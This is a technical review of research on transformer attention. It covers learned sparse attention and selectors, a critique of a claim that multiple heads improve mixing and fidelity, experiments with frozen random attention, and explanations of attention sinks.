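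Gradient descent makes small changes, but an edge is either present or absent. A text of 1,024 tokens has 523,776 possible forward edges, excluding self-loops, and there is no smooth path from one selection of edges to another. If the designer removes an edge before training, the next-token gradient gives no information about the effect of adding it back. FunSearch avoids this problem because it needs only a score for each candidate. It also searches over short programs, which excludes most of the possible graphs.

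The score would be a poor training signal even if edges could vary smoothly. The gradient of minimax fidelity depends only on the worst-served token in its best round, so a step that helps this token might harm many of the other 1,023.

So gradient descent needs a smooth stand-in for the choice of edges, a smooth stand-in for the goal, or both.

### Penalising the number of paths

In *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), the network computes a score for every pair of tokens in every layer and converts it into the probability that the edge between them is open. A random draw then decides whether the edge is open. In the gradient calculation, the Gumbel-softmax trick replaces this all-or-nothing draw with a smooth approximation, so training on the loss can raise or lower the edge's probability.

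Counting open edges isn't enough, since information can travel through several layers. Lei and colleagues therefore count paths with the matrix

Ā = (M_L + I) ... (M₂ + I)(M₁ + I),

where M_l records the open edges in layer l as ones, and the identity matrix I represents the residual connection. If token 2 receives from token 1 in the first layer and token 3 receives from token 2 in the second, Ā contains a path from token 1 to token 3, although neither layer connects them directly. Training minimises the expected number of paths while holding the prediction error at or below that of a fully connected model.

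The models predicted the movement of objects in two simulated environments and in real traffic. For the simulations, Lei and colleagues knew which objects really influenced each other, and for traffic they used human judgements. They counted the edges on which the learned graph and this reference disagreed:

| | Error with penalty | Error without | Wrong edges with penalty | Wrong edges without |
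|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 8.60 | 8.83 | 1.51 | 6.37 |
| Physics simulation | 246.6 | 265.5 | 1.17 | 6.29 |
| Traffic | 0.52 | 0.51 | 6.84 | 10.6 |

An ordinary transformer predicted nearly as well but recovered the true connections much less accurately, even though Lei and colleagues used the most favourable cutoff to read its graph from the attention weights. In these environments, a model could predict well without an accurate internal map of what influences what, and training on the prediction loss alone didn't produce one.

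Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to video games in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*. Their network learns by reinforcement learning, so its main loss rewards successful play. An extra loss penalises the squared difference between the fraction of open paths and a target, usually 5%. Both losses train the choice of edges, with the extra loss setting how many paths stay open and the reward loss largely determining which ones.

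On unseen levels of a dodgeball game, the average score rose from 3.85 with ordinary attention to 10.95 with sparse attention. In a maze game it rose only from 4.88 to 5.41, and Horsch and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to mazes requiring information from almost the whole screen. The dodgeball score also more than doubled on the training levels, so sparsity helped the network learn the game as well as transfer to new levels.

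Neither version optimises mixing time or fidelity. Penalising paths could even slow mixing, because faster mixing is associated with more paths to the end when every token has the same number of outgoing edges.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to language models in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They used a simpler penalty on the number of open edges and continued training two existing models while holding the next-token loss near its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with an original loss of 3.48. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%, with a target of 2.29 compared with an original 2.25. Explaining most of GPT-2's behaviour on a copying task required 61 attention heads in the original model but only 9 in the sparse one.

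A model can therefore reach roughly this loss without dense attention. Next-token training had left almost all of these edges open because closing them reduced the loss little or not at all, and a small penalty was enough to close them. The sequences were short, though, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, and longer texts may need more edges.

### Training a selector for attention

Full attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, so companies that build language models have a practical reason to choose edges well. *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, by Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), adds a small selector to each attention layer. The selector scores the earlier tokens, groups them into blocks of 128 and picks 16 blocks, always including the current one. The main attention then covers only those blocks, at most 2,048 tokens.

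Picking the 16 highest scores creates the same problem as deleting edges. A slight change in a score usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the next-token loss provides no useful gradient for the selector. Lai and colleagues train the selector with a separate loss, the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between its scores and the main attention's weights. This loss updates only the selector. The next-token loss trains the main attention, which the selector learns to imitate, so next-token prediction affects the choice of edges only indirectly. *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (2026) describes a similar method with a frozen language model as the teacher.

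The selector learns by imitating the main attention. During a short warm-up, the main attention covers the whole text, so the selector can learn from all of it. After that, the comparison includes only tokens that the selector has already picked, so training gives it no direct signal to pick a block it has wrongly ignored.

In a smaller, 10-billion-parameter model, Lai and colleagues also tried training the selector through the next-token loss. They had the selector compute its own attention output and added it to the layer's, so the loss's gradient could reach the selector's parameters. The model did well on short texts but badly at finding information in long ones. The gradient improved the selector's extra output but didn't teach it which blocks to pick. Imitation alone improved retrieval but hurt performance on short texts. Combining the two methods worked best at first, but the extra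 output became unnecessary once the researchers introduced the warm-up.

Lai and colleagues also let the imitation loss reach the rest of the network. At high strength, it made training diverge within a few hundred steps. At lower strength, the selector matched the main attention better, but general ability slowly declined. They attribute the decline to the main attention becoming simpler, which also made it easier to imitate.

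With the final recipe, a 109-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens had a loss curve almost indistinguishable from that of full attention. In smaller experiments, a fixed pattern with the same token budget, consisting of the first block and a sliding window, predicted text from agent tasks less well than the method did throughout training. This is some evidence against choosing one graph for all texts, although the experiments did not include a fixed pattern as carefully designed as the FS graph.

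The next-token loss can train the selector directly if the selector's scores change how much attention each block gets. *SAS* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns these scores into positive numbers called gates and adds their logarithms to the attention scores before the softmax. A block with a higher gate gets more attention, and the next-token gradient can adjust the gate. The selection of the top blocks is still all-or-nothing, but the ranking behind it is trainable. *UNIQUE* (2026) uses a similar soft gate that concentrates the gradient on blocks near the cutoff.

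Li and colleagues compared their method with an imitation-trained selector of the same design, keeping the language model frozen. On a set of difficult science questions, a 4-billion-parameter model limited to attending to 1,024 tokens scored 50.4% with their method and 39.8% with the imitation-trained selector, compared with 56.2% with full attention. At 4,096 tokens, the two selectors performed almost equally well. It makes sense that the training signal matters most when the model can attend to few tokens, because the tokens the original model attends to aren't necessarily the ones most useful for its prediction.

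The form of the gates made an even bigger difference. When each gate could open independently, training pushed them all towards fully open, and the selector lost its ability to rank blocks. That version scored 17.0% on the same questions with a budget of 2,048 tokens, compared with 54.4% when a softmax forced the earlier blocks to compete for a fixed total. Both selectors were trained on the next-token loss, but distinguishing between blocks helped reduce that loss only when the blocks had to compete.

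## Mixing and fidelity in trained multi-head attention

Selectors and gates change a network's edges by adding new parts. An ordinary transformer already has several attention heads in every layer, and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde argued in 2025 that this alone can speed up mixing and raise fidelity. The argument combines mathematics about what several heads can do with an assumption that training will make them do it.

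### From several heads to faster mixing

The first premise is that each head in a layer is its own feedforward graph, with edge weights that depend on the text. Vitvitskyi and colleagues had used one graph for the network's whole forward pass. The heads' graphs all end at the last position, so merging them doesn't change where a random walk finishes.

The second premise is that a layer merges its heads into a weighted average,

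W̄ = Σₕ αₕ W⁽ʰ⁾,

where the weights αₕ are never negative and sum to one. At each step, the walker picks head h with probability αₕ and follows an edge in that head's graph. A real layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by a learned projection matrix. The argument treats this projection as if it supplied the weights αₕ.

Suppose that in head h, a walker at any position before the last moves forward with probability at least pₕ. In the merged graph, this probability is at least p = Σₕ αₕpₕ. The walker needs at most N = n − 1 forward moves to reach the end of a text of n tokens. After 2N/p steps, it has made 2N forward moves on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a total strays from its average, the chance that it has made fewer than N is at most e^(−pN). The mixing time is therefore at most about 2N/p.

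This bound is valid but very loose, because it depends on the number of forward moves and not their length. For 100 tokens, the smallest forward probability is 1/2 both on the line and in the full graph, so the bound is 396 steps for each. The expected times from the first token are 198 steps on the line and about 6 in the full graph. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde also uses 2N/p with the largest pₕ as a lower limit on mixing time, which can't be right if the full graph takes only about 6 steps.

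Since p is a weighted average of the pₕ, it is largest when all the weight is on the head with the highest forward probability. The paper relies on training to put the weight there, assuming that "gradient descent will likely try to optimize for an optimal combination". This assumption is the argument's only link between training and mixing time, and the paper gives no separate reason to believe it. Gradient descent changes the projection matrix in whatever way lowers the loss, which may raise p, lower it or leave it unchanged. The supposed optimum is also strange for a theory of multi-head attention, since it gives no weight to any head except one.

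The number of heads should also matter because, if the pₕ are independent random draws, having more heads makes at least one high value more likely. If each head has a 0.2 probability of exceeding some threshold, the chance that at least one of 16 heads exceeds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. But under equal weights the expected value of p is the same for 16 heads as for one, so this argument still depends on training to favour the fastest head. It also assumes that the draws are independent, which isn't true of heads that train together.

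Merging heads can make the walk faster than the fastest head alone, contrary to Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's conclusion. Suppose there are three tokens and two heads. In the first head, the walker leaves token 1 with probability 0.9 and token 2 with probability 0.1, and in the second head these probabilities are swapped. Either head alone takes 1/0.9 + 1/0.1 ≈ 11.1 steps on average to pass through both tokens. With equal weights, the walker leaves each token with probability 0.5 and needs only 4 steps. Neither head has to dominate, because each speeds up the step that is slow in the other.

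### Two heads with higher fidelity than either alone

The fidelity half of the paper uses a similar idea. If one head connects token 1 to token 2 and another connects token 2 to token 3, the two heads together carry something from token 1 to token 3, though neither does alone. With equal weights and self-loops, token 1 makes up 1/16 of token 3 after two rounds of averaging.

The main example has four tokens. The first head is the line from the earlier calculation, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 with self-loops, whose minimax fidelity is 0.375. The second head is the same line with the first two tokens swapped, 2 → 1 → 3 → 4, so its minimax fidelity is also 0.375. After an equal merger, tokens 1 and 2 each keep three quarters of their own content per round and take a quarter from the other, and their shares in the last position both rise towards 0.5. Tokens 3 and 4 each have a share of 0.5 there after the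 first round, so the merged graph has a minimax fidelity of 0.5.

The edge 2 → 1 runs backwards, so it is not allowed under the causal mask or the paper's definition of a feedforward graph. But the example depends on this edge to preserve token 2's signal.

The effect is weaker but still present if we keep the first head and give the second only the forward edges 1 → 4, 2 → 3 and 3 → 4, plus self-loops. The second head alone then has a minimax fidelity of 0.333. In the equal merger, token 2 is still the worst served, but its share peaks at 0.392 in the fourth round, slightly above the better head's 0.375. So merging a language model's heads can in principle give higher fidelity than any of them has alone.

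The paper's conclusion is more careful than its argument, because it concedes that training improves mixing time and fidelity only indirectly. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde writes there that "the model must find them useful for the task at hand." The result of any experiment therefore depends critically on the choice of task.

### The experiment

Sáez de Ocáriz Borde trained small transformers on 5,000 random sequences of 100 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 256. In the *copy* task, the target is the sequence itself. In the *shift* task, every token moves one place to the right and the last moves to the front, so the target is x₁₀₀, x₁, x₂, ..., x₉₉.

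Every model had a causal mask, four layers, vectors of width 64, and 1, 4, 8 or 16 heads. The heads split the 64 dimensions evenly to keep the number of parameters constant, so each head had 64 dimensions in the one-head model and 4 in the 16-head model.

Mixing time and fidelity were measured separately for each layer. The heads' attention matrices were first merged into one, with each head weighted by the size of its block in the output projection. To measure mixing time, 500 walks were simulated from every position in every sequence, each stopping at the last token or after 100 steps. The reported mixing time is the average over all starting positions, because using the worst one would have required much longer walks. To measure fidelity, the merged matrix was applied up to 100 times and each token's largest share at any step was found. Fidelity is the smallest of these values.

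Each cell below gives the mixing time in steps, followed by the fidelity as a percentage.

| Task | Heads | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 3.8 / 0.30% | 77.9 / 0% | 78.7 / 0% | 73.5 / 0% |
| Copy | 4 | 3.7 / 0.45% | 3.7 / 0.28% | 3.9 / 0.18% | 7.8 / 0.01% |
| Copy | 8 | 3.7 / 0.50% | 3.7 / 0.35% | 3.8 / 0.19% | 3.7 / 0.16% |
| Copy | 16 | 3.6 / 0.58% | 3.7 / 0.49% | 3.6 / 0.34% | 3.7 / 0.25% |
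| Shift | 1 | 27.0 / 0% | 47.8 / 0% | 47.2 / 0% | 43.1 / 0% |
| Shift | 4 | 3.6 / 0.53% | 3.9 / 0.48% | 45.8 / 0% | 31.3 / 0% |
| Shift | 8 | 3.6 / 0.54% | 3.8 / 0.63% | 4.7 / 0.53% | 47.5 / 0% |
| Shift | 16 | 3.6 / 0.65% | 3.8 / 0.60% | 4.4 / 0.52% | 41.9 / 0% |

Models with more heads generally mix faster and have higher fidelity, as the argument predicts. The clear exception is the last layer in the shift task, where mixing takes 31 to 48 steps and fidelity rounds to zero for every number of heads. The paper notes that this layer seems to do poorly but doesn't explain why.

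### What the tasks require

As described, the copy task needs no attention. Position i has to output token xᵢ, which is already in its residual stream, so a model could solve the task perfectly even if all its attention heads output zero.

The shift task needs very little more, because position i has to output xᵢ₋₁ and so needs information only from the previous token. Position 1 is the exception because its answer is x₁₀₀, which the causal mask hides. On new random sequences, the best strategy at position 1 is to give each of the 256 tokens equal probability, for a loss of ln 256 ≈ 5.55. Averaged over 100 positions, this adds about 0.055 to the loss, which no arrangement of heads can remove.

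Neither task's loss depends on moving information from distant tokens to the last position, which needs only x₁₀₀ for copying and x₉₉ for shifting. Mixing time and minimax fidelity measure how quickly and sharply information from *every* token reaches that position. By the paper's own criterion, the loss did not reward improving either property.

The slow layers may be the ones that solve the shift task. If every position attends only to the previous one, a walker advances one token per step and takes 49.5 steps on average. Every model trained on the shift has at least one layer that takes between 42 and 48 steps, and no model trained on copying has such a layer. One layer of this kind is enough to solve the task everywhere except position 1.

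Perfect previous-token attention would give a fidelity of 100%, since each token would eventually reach the last position undiluted, but a small deviation can reduce fidelity sharply. If each position put 90% of its attention on the previous token and 10% on the first, the first token would be a mild attention sink (a common pattern that the next section examines). Token 2 would then need 98 hops to reach the last position, keeping 90% of its share at each hop, so its share there would peak at about 0.003%. The walk would still take about 49 steps, provided that each token's outgoing weights are rescaled to sum to one. This pattern would fit both odd figures, although the published averages aren't enough to confirm that the models use it.

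If this reading is right, lowering the loss on the shift task slowed mixing. A network that began with nearly uniform attention had to mix more slowly in at least one layer to find the previous token.

### Missing baselines

The paper reports no measurements from untrained networks, so its figures can't show that training improved anything. Gelberg and colleagues found that transformers without position embeddings start with nearly uniform attention, which allows a rough baseline. Under exactly uniform attention over 100 tokens, the average walk takes between 5 and 6 steps, depending on how one converts attention weights into walking probabilities. Position embeddings could shift that baseline somewhat.

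The fast layers in the table, at 3.6 to 3.9 steps, are slightly below this baseline, and the slow ones are far above it. So the large difference between one head and many on the copy task probably arose because the single-head model moved far from uniform attention while the multi-head models stayed close to where they started, not because the multi-head models learned to mix fast. For copying, it is sensible for each token to shift its attention mostly to itself, because this keeps other tokens' content out of the answer.

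The baseline for fidelity is uniform averaging, which over 100 positions gives every token a share of 1% after one round. The highest fidelity in the table is 0.65%, so training may well have lowered fidelity in all of these models, and by less in those with more heads.

Sáez de Ocáriz Borde also compared each merged layer with its own best head, which tests more directly whether heads raise each other's fidelity. Across both tasks and all the multi-head models, the merged layer scored higher in 11 of 24 comparisons, the best head scored higher in 7, and they tied in 6. On copying alone, the best head scored higher in 6 comparisons and the merged layer in 4. The largest gain from merging was from 0.11% to 0.43%, in the second layer of a four-head model. Merging can therefore improve a lot on a poor head, but this layer still scored below uniform averaging.

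Because the total width was fixed, adding heads also made each head narrower. With 16 heads, queries and keys have only 4 dimensions, which makes it harder to single out one position among 100. Narrow heads may therefore stay closer to uniform attention, which would produce fast mixing without any cooperation between heads. Averaging 16 different patterns also blurs them, even when each one is sharp. Separating these effects would require varying the number of heads at a fixed width per head.

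Finally, the paper reports neither the loss nor the accuracy of any model, so we can't tell whether the models with better mixing made better predictions, or whether all of them solved the tasks equally well. This is the most serious omission, because the question is whether these properties help prediction.

Multiple heads could be useful for reasons unrelated to mixing. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* treats attention as keeping track of links between items, such as a pronoun and the name it refers to, and proves that the budget a layer needs grows with the number of links it must distinguish. Extra heads might therefore help a model by reducing confusion between links, even if information travels no faster. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that one function may be spread over several heads and become visible only when their outputs are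 added together. This supports measuring heads jointly, but using a single weight per head is crude because it ignores which directions of the residual stream each head writes to.

Earlier research on pruning raises a similar doubt, because it found that many attention heads can be removed after training with little loss in performance. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde suggests that the benefits of adding heads may level off beyond a few, or that extra heads may help during training and become redundant afterwards. Both explanations are possible, and under either one, any contribution the spare heads make to mixing would be replaceable.

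### Transformers with frozen attention

If learned attention patterns are what matters, performance should suffer when training can't change them. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, tested this at Princeton with two modified transformers:

- In *Frozen-QK*, the matrices that produce queries and keys keep their random starting values. Everything else trains normally. Attention still depends on the text, and training can change it indirectly by changing the vectors that go into the frozen matrices.
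- In *MixiT*, short for Mixing Transformer, each head has a fixed random matrix in place of attention. Its pattern is the same for every text and never changes in training. The embeddings, value matrices and feedforward layers still learn.

MixiT is therefore the stricter test. Its mixing matrix is an identity matrix, which preserves each token's own content, plus small random weights centred so that each row still sums to one. Some of these weights are negative, so the random-walk definition of mixing time doesn't apply directly.

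Dong and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each task. The last two rows show next-token loss, where lower is better, and the other rows show accuracy.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 599 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking balanced brackets | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
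| Retrieving a value by its key | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Following a chain of matches (k-hop) | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Loss on Wikipedia text | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Loss on educational web text | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Performance on the first four tasks does not drop when the attention pattern is random and fixed. Arithmetic and bracket-checking need information from many positions, but the positions that matter are much the same in every example, so the trained parts of the network can adapt to the fixed pattern. Sentiment seems to depend mostly on which words a review contains.

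MixiT fails almost completely at retrieval, where the model sees up to 30 key–value pairs in random order, then a key whose value it has to give. It scores 11.2%, while choosing one of the values in the sequence at random would be right about 13% of the time, which suggests that it learned little or nothing about matching keys. In the k-hop task, the model repeatedly looks up the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one, up to 16 times. MixiT gets about half of these right.

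The usual solution to both tasks is an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. This requires attention that depends on the text. Dong and colleagues found that an induction head had formed in Frozen-QK, although the query and key matrices never changed. A head in the first layer attended to the previous token, and a head in the second used that information to find the right value. Training built this mechanism by adjusting the vectors and value matrices. However, Frozen-QK's accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's as the number of pairs grew.

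A theorem in the same paper helps explain why models with random frozen queries and keys can still do so much. Even with that restriction, one layer of multi-head attention and a feedforward network can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded set of inputs. The theorem concerns what a sufficiently large network can represent, so it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find a good solution at a practical size.

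On language modelling, freezing queries and keys raises the loss by 0.11 on web text and 0.29 on Wikipedia. An increase of 0.11 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 10%. MixiT raises the loss by 1.03 and 0.95, which lowers that probability by more than 60%. So learned query and key matrices help predict text but are partly replaceable, at least in these small models with 256-token sequences, while attention that responds to the text is much harder to replace.

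Slow mixing doesn't easily explain MixiT's failures, because its random matrices connect positions directly. But MixiT can't retrieve from a different source for each text. Mixing time and minimax fidelity don't measure this ability, because good retrieval means ignoring nearly every token.

Dong and colleagues also found that adding heads to MixiT improved accuracy on ten-digit addition and bracket-checking, though not on sentiment. They attribute this to each head supplying another random pattern for the feedforward layers to use, with diminishing returns as the heads get narrower. This resembles the diversity that Sáez de Ocáriz Borde had in mind, but training can't have discovered it here, since the designer chose the number of heads and their patterns were set at random.

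Good signal transmission in a random network also took some design. An earlier kind of random transformer, in which only the input and output embeddings are trained, solved ten-digit addition perfectly with 2 layers but reached only 22.9% accuracy with 16, compared with 100% for MixiT. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to token representations collapsing towards each other. MixiT's protection against this over-mixing is imposed by design, through carefully scaled matrices.

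Freezing attention also impaired memorisation. When models with limited capacity had to memorise random associations, the standard transformer recalled all of them, Frozen-QK recalled 69% and MixiT 67%. Freezing the feedforward layers instead reduced recall to 19%. Attention therefore contributes to memorisation even though the task does not require information to travel far. Measures of long-distance transport would not capture this benefit either.

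### An experiment that would settle the question

The Princeton comparison measures performance, while the multi-head experiment measures mixing and fidelity instead. A decisive experiment would measure all three in the same models, on tasks that differ in how much information the last position needs.

Take sequences of 100 tokens, made up of key–value pairs followed by a query, and score only the answer at the last position. Three versions of the task would use identical inputs:

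1. The answer is the query itself, so no information has to move.
2. The answer is the value paired with the query, so one distant token has to arrive clearly.
3. The answer is whether the values add up to an odd or even number, so every value has to arrive.

The researchers would train models with 1, 4, 8 and 16 heads, once with a fixed total width and once with a fixed width per head, using several random starts for each. They would record the loss, mixing time and fidelity before training and at regular intervals during it. They should multiply the attention matrices of successive layers, including the residual connections, because each layer acts only once. They should also report the share of the token that holds the answer. In the second task, that share should rise while minimax fidelity falls, since more attention to the right token leaves less for the others.

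If the relevant signal gets sharper only in the tasks that need it, training sharpens it because it helps prediction. If it also gets sharper in the first task, which does not need it, the change is a by-product of training. If the sharper signal is already present before training, it comes from the architecture. Comparisons with Frozen-QK and MixiT versions would show how much of any improvement depends on learned attention.

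The last step is to intervene with an extra loss term, which could hold the answer token's share at its untrained level in some models and raise it in others. If the first group does worse on retrieval, recovers when the term is removed, and shows no similar damage on the first task, then sharp transmission would be useful for retrieval. If the first group learns to retrieve just as well, another part of the network is compensating, perhaps feedforward layers that amplify a faint signal. Repeating the intervention on ordinary text, with the number of training tokens held fixed, would show whether sharp transmission also improves next-token prediction.

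## Attention sinks as a learned limit on mixing

In many large language models, most attention heads put much of their weight on the first token of the text. That token is often only a marker that developers place at the start of every text, and it carries no information about what comes next. Researchers call a token that attracts attention like this an attention sink. Sinks develop during ordinary next-token training, although no term in the loss directly rewards them. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful because they slow the mixing of information between tokens. The main rival explanation is that sinks effectively turn off heads that have nothing useful to add.

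### Over-mixing and the nearly idle head

Every attention layer adds a weighted average of earlier content to each position, and stacking many layers can therefore cause over-mixing. In the extreme form, rank collapse, all the vectors in a text approach their common average. Barbero and colleagues also consider a weaker condition, representational collapse, in which the vectors of the last two tokens become nearly equal. This can happen when a text ends in a repeated token, as the text before it gets longer. Rank collapse implies representational collapse, because two vectors close to the average must be close to each other, but the reverse doesn't hold.

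*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier proofs of rank collapse. The best-known proof shows that collapse is extremely fast as layers are added, but it assumes a transformer with no residual connections, normalisation or feedforward layers. An example with two tokens, a and b, shows how much the residual connection helps. Suppose that attention passes on their content unchanged. Token a comes first and attends only to itself, while b attends equally to both.

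- Without a residual connection, b becomes ½a + ½b in each layer. The difference between the tokens halves every time, and 0.1% of it is left after ten layers.
- With a residual connection, a becomes 2a and b becomes 1.5b + 0.5a. Relative to the size of a, the difference shrinks by a factor of 0.75 per layer, and 5.6% is left after ten layers.
- Now put a start marker with a value vector of zero before both tokens, and let each token give it 0.9 of its attention. Then a becomes 1.1a and b becomes 1.05b + 0.05a. The factor is 0.955, and 63% of the difference is left after ten layers.

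The marker protects the difference only because its value vector is small and the residual connection preserves each token's own content. In the plain repeated averaging that defines fidelity, a sink would worsen over-mixing, because every position would soon hold a near copy of the first token.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head that works this way in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start marker has the smallest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

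### The case that sinks slow mixing

Barbero and colleagues measure mixing by sensitivity, or how much a small change in one token's starting vector alters another position's final vector, rather than by the formal mixing time. For token i, position n and a model with L layers, they prove that

‖∂vₙ⁽ᴸ⁾ / ∂vᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ Cᴸ · Σ ᾱ⁽ᴸ⁾ · … · ᾱ⁽²⁾ · ᾱ⁽¹⁾.

The sum runs over every L-step route from i to n, and each term is the product of the attention weights along one route. Each ᾱ is the sum of the weights of all the heads in a layer, plus a term for the residual connection when the route stays in place. C limits how much any layer can amplify a change.

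A sink lowers the right-hand side because the first position can attend only to itself, so a change in a later token never reaches it. Routes that start at a later token therefore can't pass through the first position, and attention to that position adds nothing to their weight. If a model with one head per layer puts 0.8 of each position's attention on the first token, a route with three jumps between later tokens has a weight of at most 0.2³ = 0.008.

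This is only an upper limit, and the real sensitivity could be far below it. The derivation also treats attention weights as fixed, although changing a word can change them. Barbero and colleagues nevertheless use the bound to predict that sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The prediction about model size fits the bound, which grows with the number of layers and heads. But the bound, summed over all starting tokens, doesn't grow with text length, because the weights entering a position add up to the same total however long the text is. The prediction about length therefore depends more on earlier findings that attention becomes more diffuse over long texts.

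The researchers tested the idea in a trained model, Gemma 7B, using a paragraph about Shakespeare. They changed "greatest" to "best", which kept the number of tokens the same, and ran both versions with and without the start marker. Without the marker, the change spread much further through the model, and the plotted attention patterns were smoother. In a separate test with addition problems, the token vectors were closer to their average without the marker, and this difference grew as the problems got longer. Both results fit the theory, but removing the marker also gives Gemma an input unlike the ones it was trained on, so some of the extra spread may come from the model working badly in general.

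The experiment on training length avoids this problem. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. They counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and models trained on longer texts had many more. All the models reached similar validation losses, so at 128 tokens a model can evidently predict about as well without sinks.

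A larger study found a different pattern. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied which positions in the text counted towards the loss:

| Positions in the loss | Sink heads | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
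| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the next-token loss, so lower is better. A maximum length of 256 produced nearly as many sinks as 4,096. The difference from the smaller models may come from size or the amount of training, since sinks accumulate during training in both studies. In the larger study, doubling the training data raised the share of sink heads from 46% to 63%.

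The last three rows are harder to reconcile with over-mixing. Models trained only on predictions far into the text had the fewest sinks, but they should have had the most if long texts create a need for sinks. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, because a head can put its spare weight on the first token and ignore distant words. However, these models still developed extremely large internal values, which usually accompany sinks. If the sink measure covers only the first token, it could have missed sinks elsewhere.

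Evidence about model size comes from Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models from Meta. Barbero and colleagues used 170 texts and a stricter threshold, counting a head as a sink only if it gave the first token more than 0.8 of its attention. The last column of the table below is derived from their figures.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Sink heads | Other heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
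| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 46.0% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73.5% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78.3% | 28 |

The share of heads that are sinks rises with model size, as predicted. But the 70-billion-parameter model has about as many non-sink heads per layer as the 8-billion one, although it has twice as many heads per layer overall. Large models may have more sinks only because more of their heads are not needed for a given text. The measurements also cover attention over only the first 64 tokens, so this comparison gives no evidence about long texts.

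### What removing the first token shows

Barbero and colleagues trained a 120-million-parameter model on text that always began with the start marker. On held-out text, 91% of its heads were sinks by the 0.3 threshold, and its loss was 2.69. When they deleted the marker at test time, the sinks disappeared and the loss rose to 7.56, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell from 6.8% to 0.05%.

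The trained model clearly relies on the marker, but this doesn't show that sinks are necessary for good prediction, because the rest of the network had adapted to the marker throughout training and had no chance to readjust. The same problem arose when researchers removed all of GPT-2's normalisation at once. Besides redirecting attention, deleting the marker puts an ordinary word in a position where the model had always seen the same special vector.

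Other models in the same experiment show how much of the damage comes from this adaptation. When training did not keep a marker in first place, the model used whatever token came first as the sink. About 65% of its heads were sinks, and its loss was 2.70 without a marker and 2.69 with one. When attention couldn't cross from one document into the next, 28% of heads were sinks and the loss was 2.67. Adding markers between documents raised the share to 83% and left the loss at 2.67.

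The share of sink heads varied from 28% to 91% while the loss varied by only 0.03. We would expect this if the loss constrained sinks only weakly. But all of these models had some sinks, so we can't tell from them whether a network would do just as well without any. Testing that requires training a network that has another way to do whatever the sink does.

### The budget that every head has to spend

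The rival account is based on softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. If the head spreads its weight over irrelevant tokens, it adds their average to the residual stream, where it can interfere with useful information. If it instead puts the weight on a token with a value vector near zero, it adds almost nothing.

A short calculation shows how next-token training can favour this solution. Let o be a head's output at some position, g the gradient of the loss with respect to o, s₁ the head's score for the first token before softmax, α₁ the resulting weight, and v₁ the first token's value vector. Then

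∂L/∂s₁ = α₁⟨g, v₁ − o⟩,

which is −α₁⟨g, o⟩ when v₁ is zero. Gradient descent therefore raises s₁ whenever ⟨g, o⟩ is positive, which means that a slightly smaller output would lower the loss. Over the whole training text, the head learns to attend to the first token in the situations where its output tends to do harm.

An irrelevant average might harm the prediction directly, or it might do so by contributing to over-mixing in later layers. The gradient g combines both effects, so we can't tell from the emergence of sinks which one matters more.

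The first position is a convenient place for a sink because the network can recognise it in any text. Sun and colleagues traced how this happens in several open models, most closely in Llama 2 7B:

1. The first token attends only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text.
2. An early feedforward layer responds to the result by producing enormous values in a few entries of the vector, which researchers call massive activations.
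3. Normalisation then scales the vector down to a standard size. Because a few entries dominate it, almost nothing else survives, and the result is nearly the same whatever the original word was.
4. Later heads can learn queries that match this nearly constant vector.

In the models examined, at least 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first, but these activations are only one way a sink can form. Adding a second normalisation to the output of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while the share of sink heads stayed at about 45% and perplexity improved slightly.

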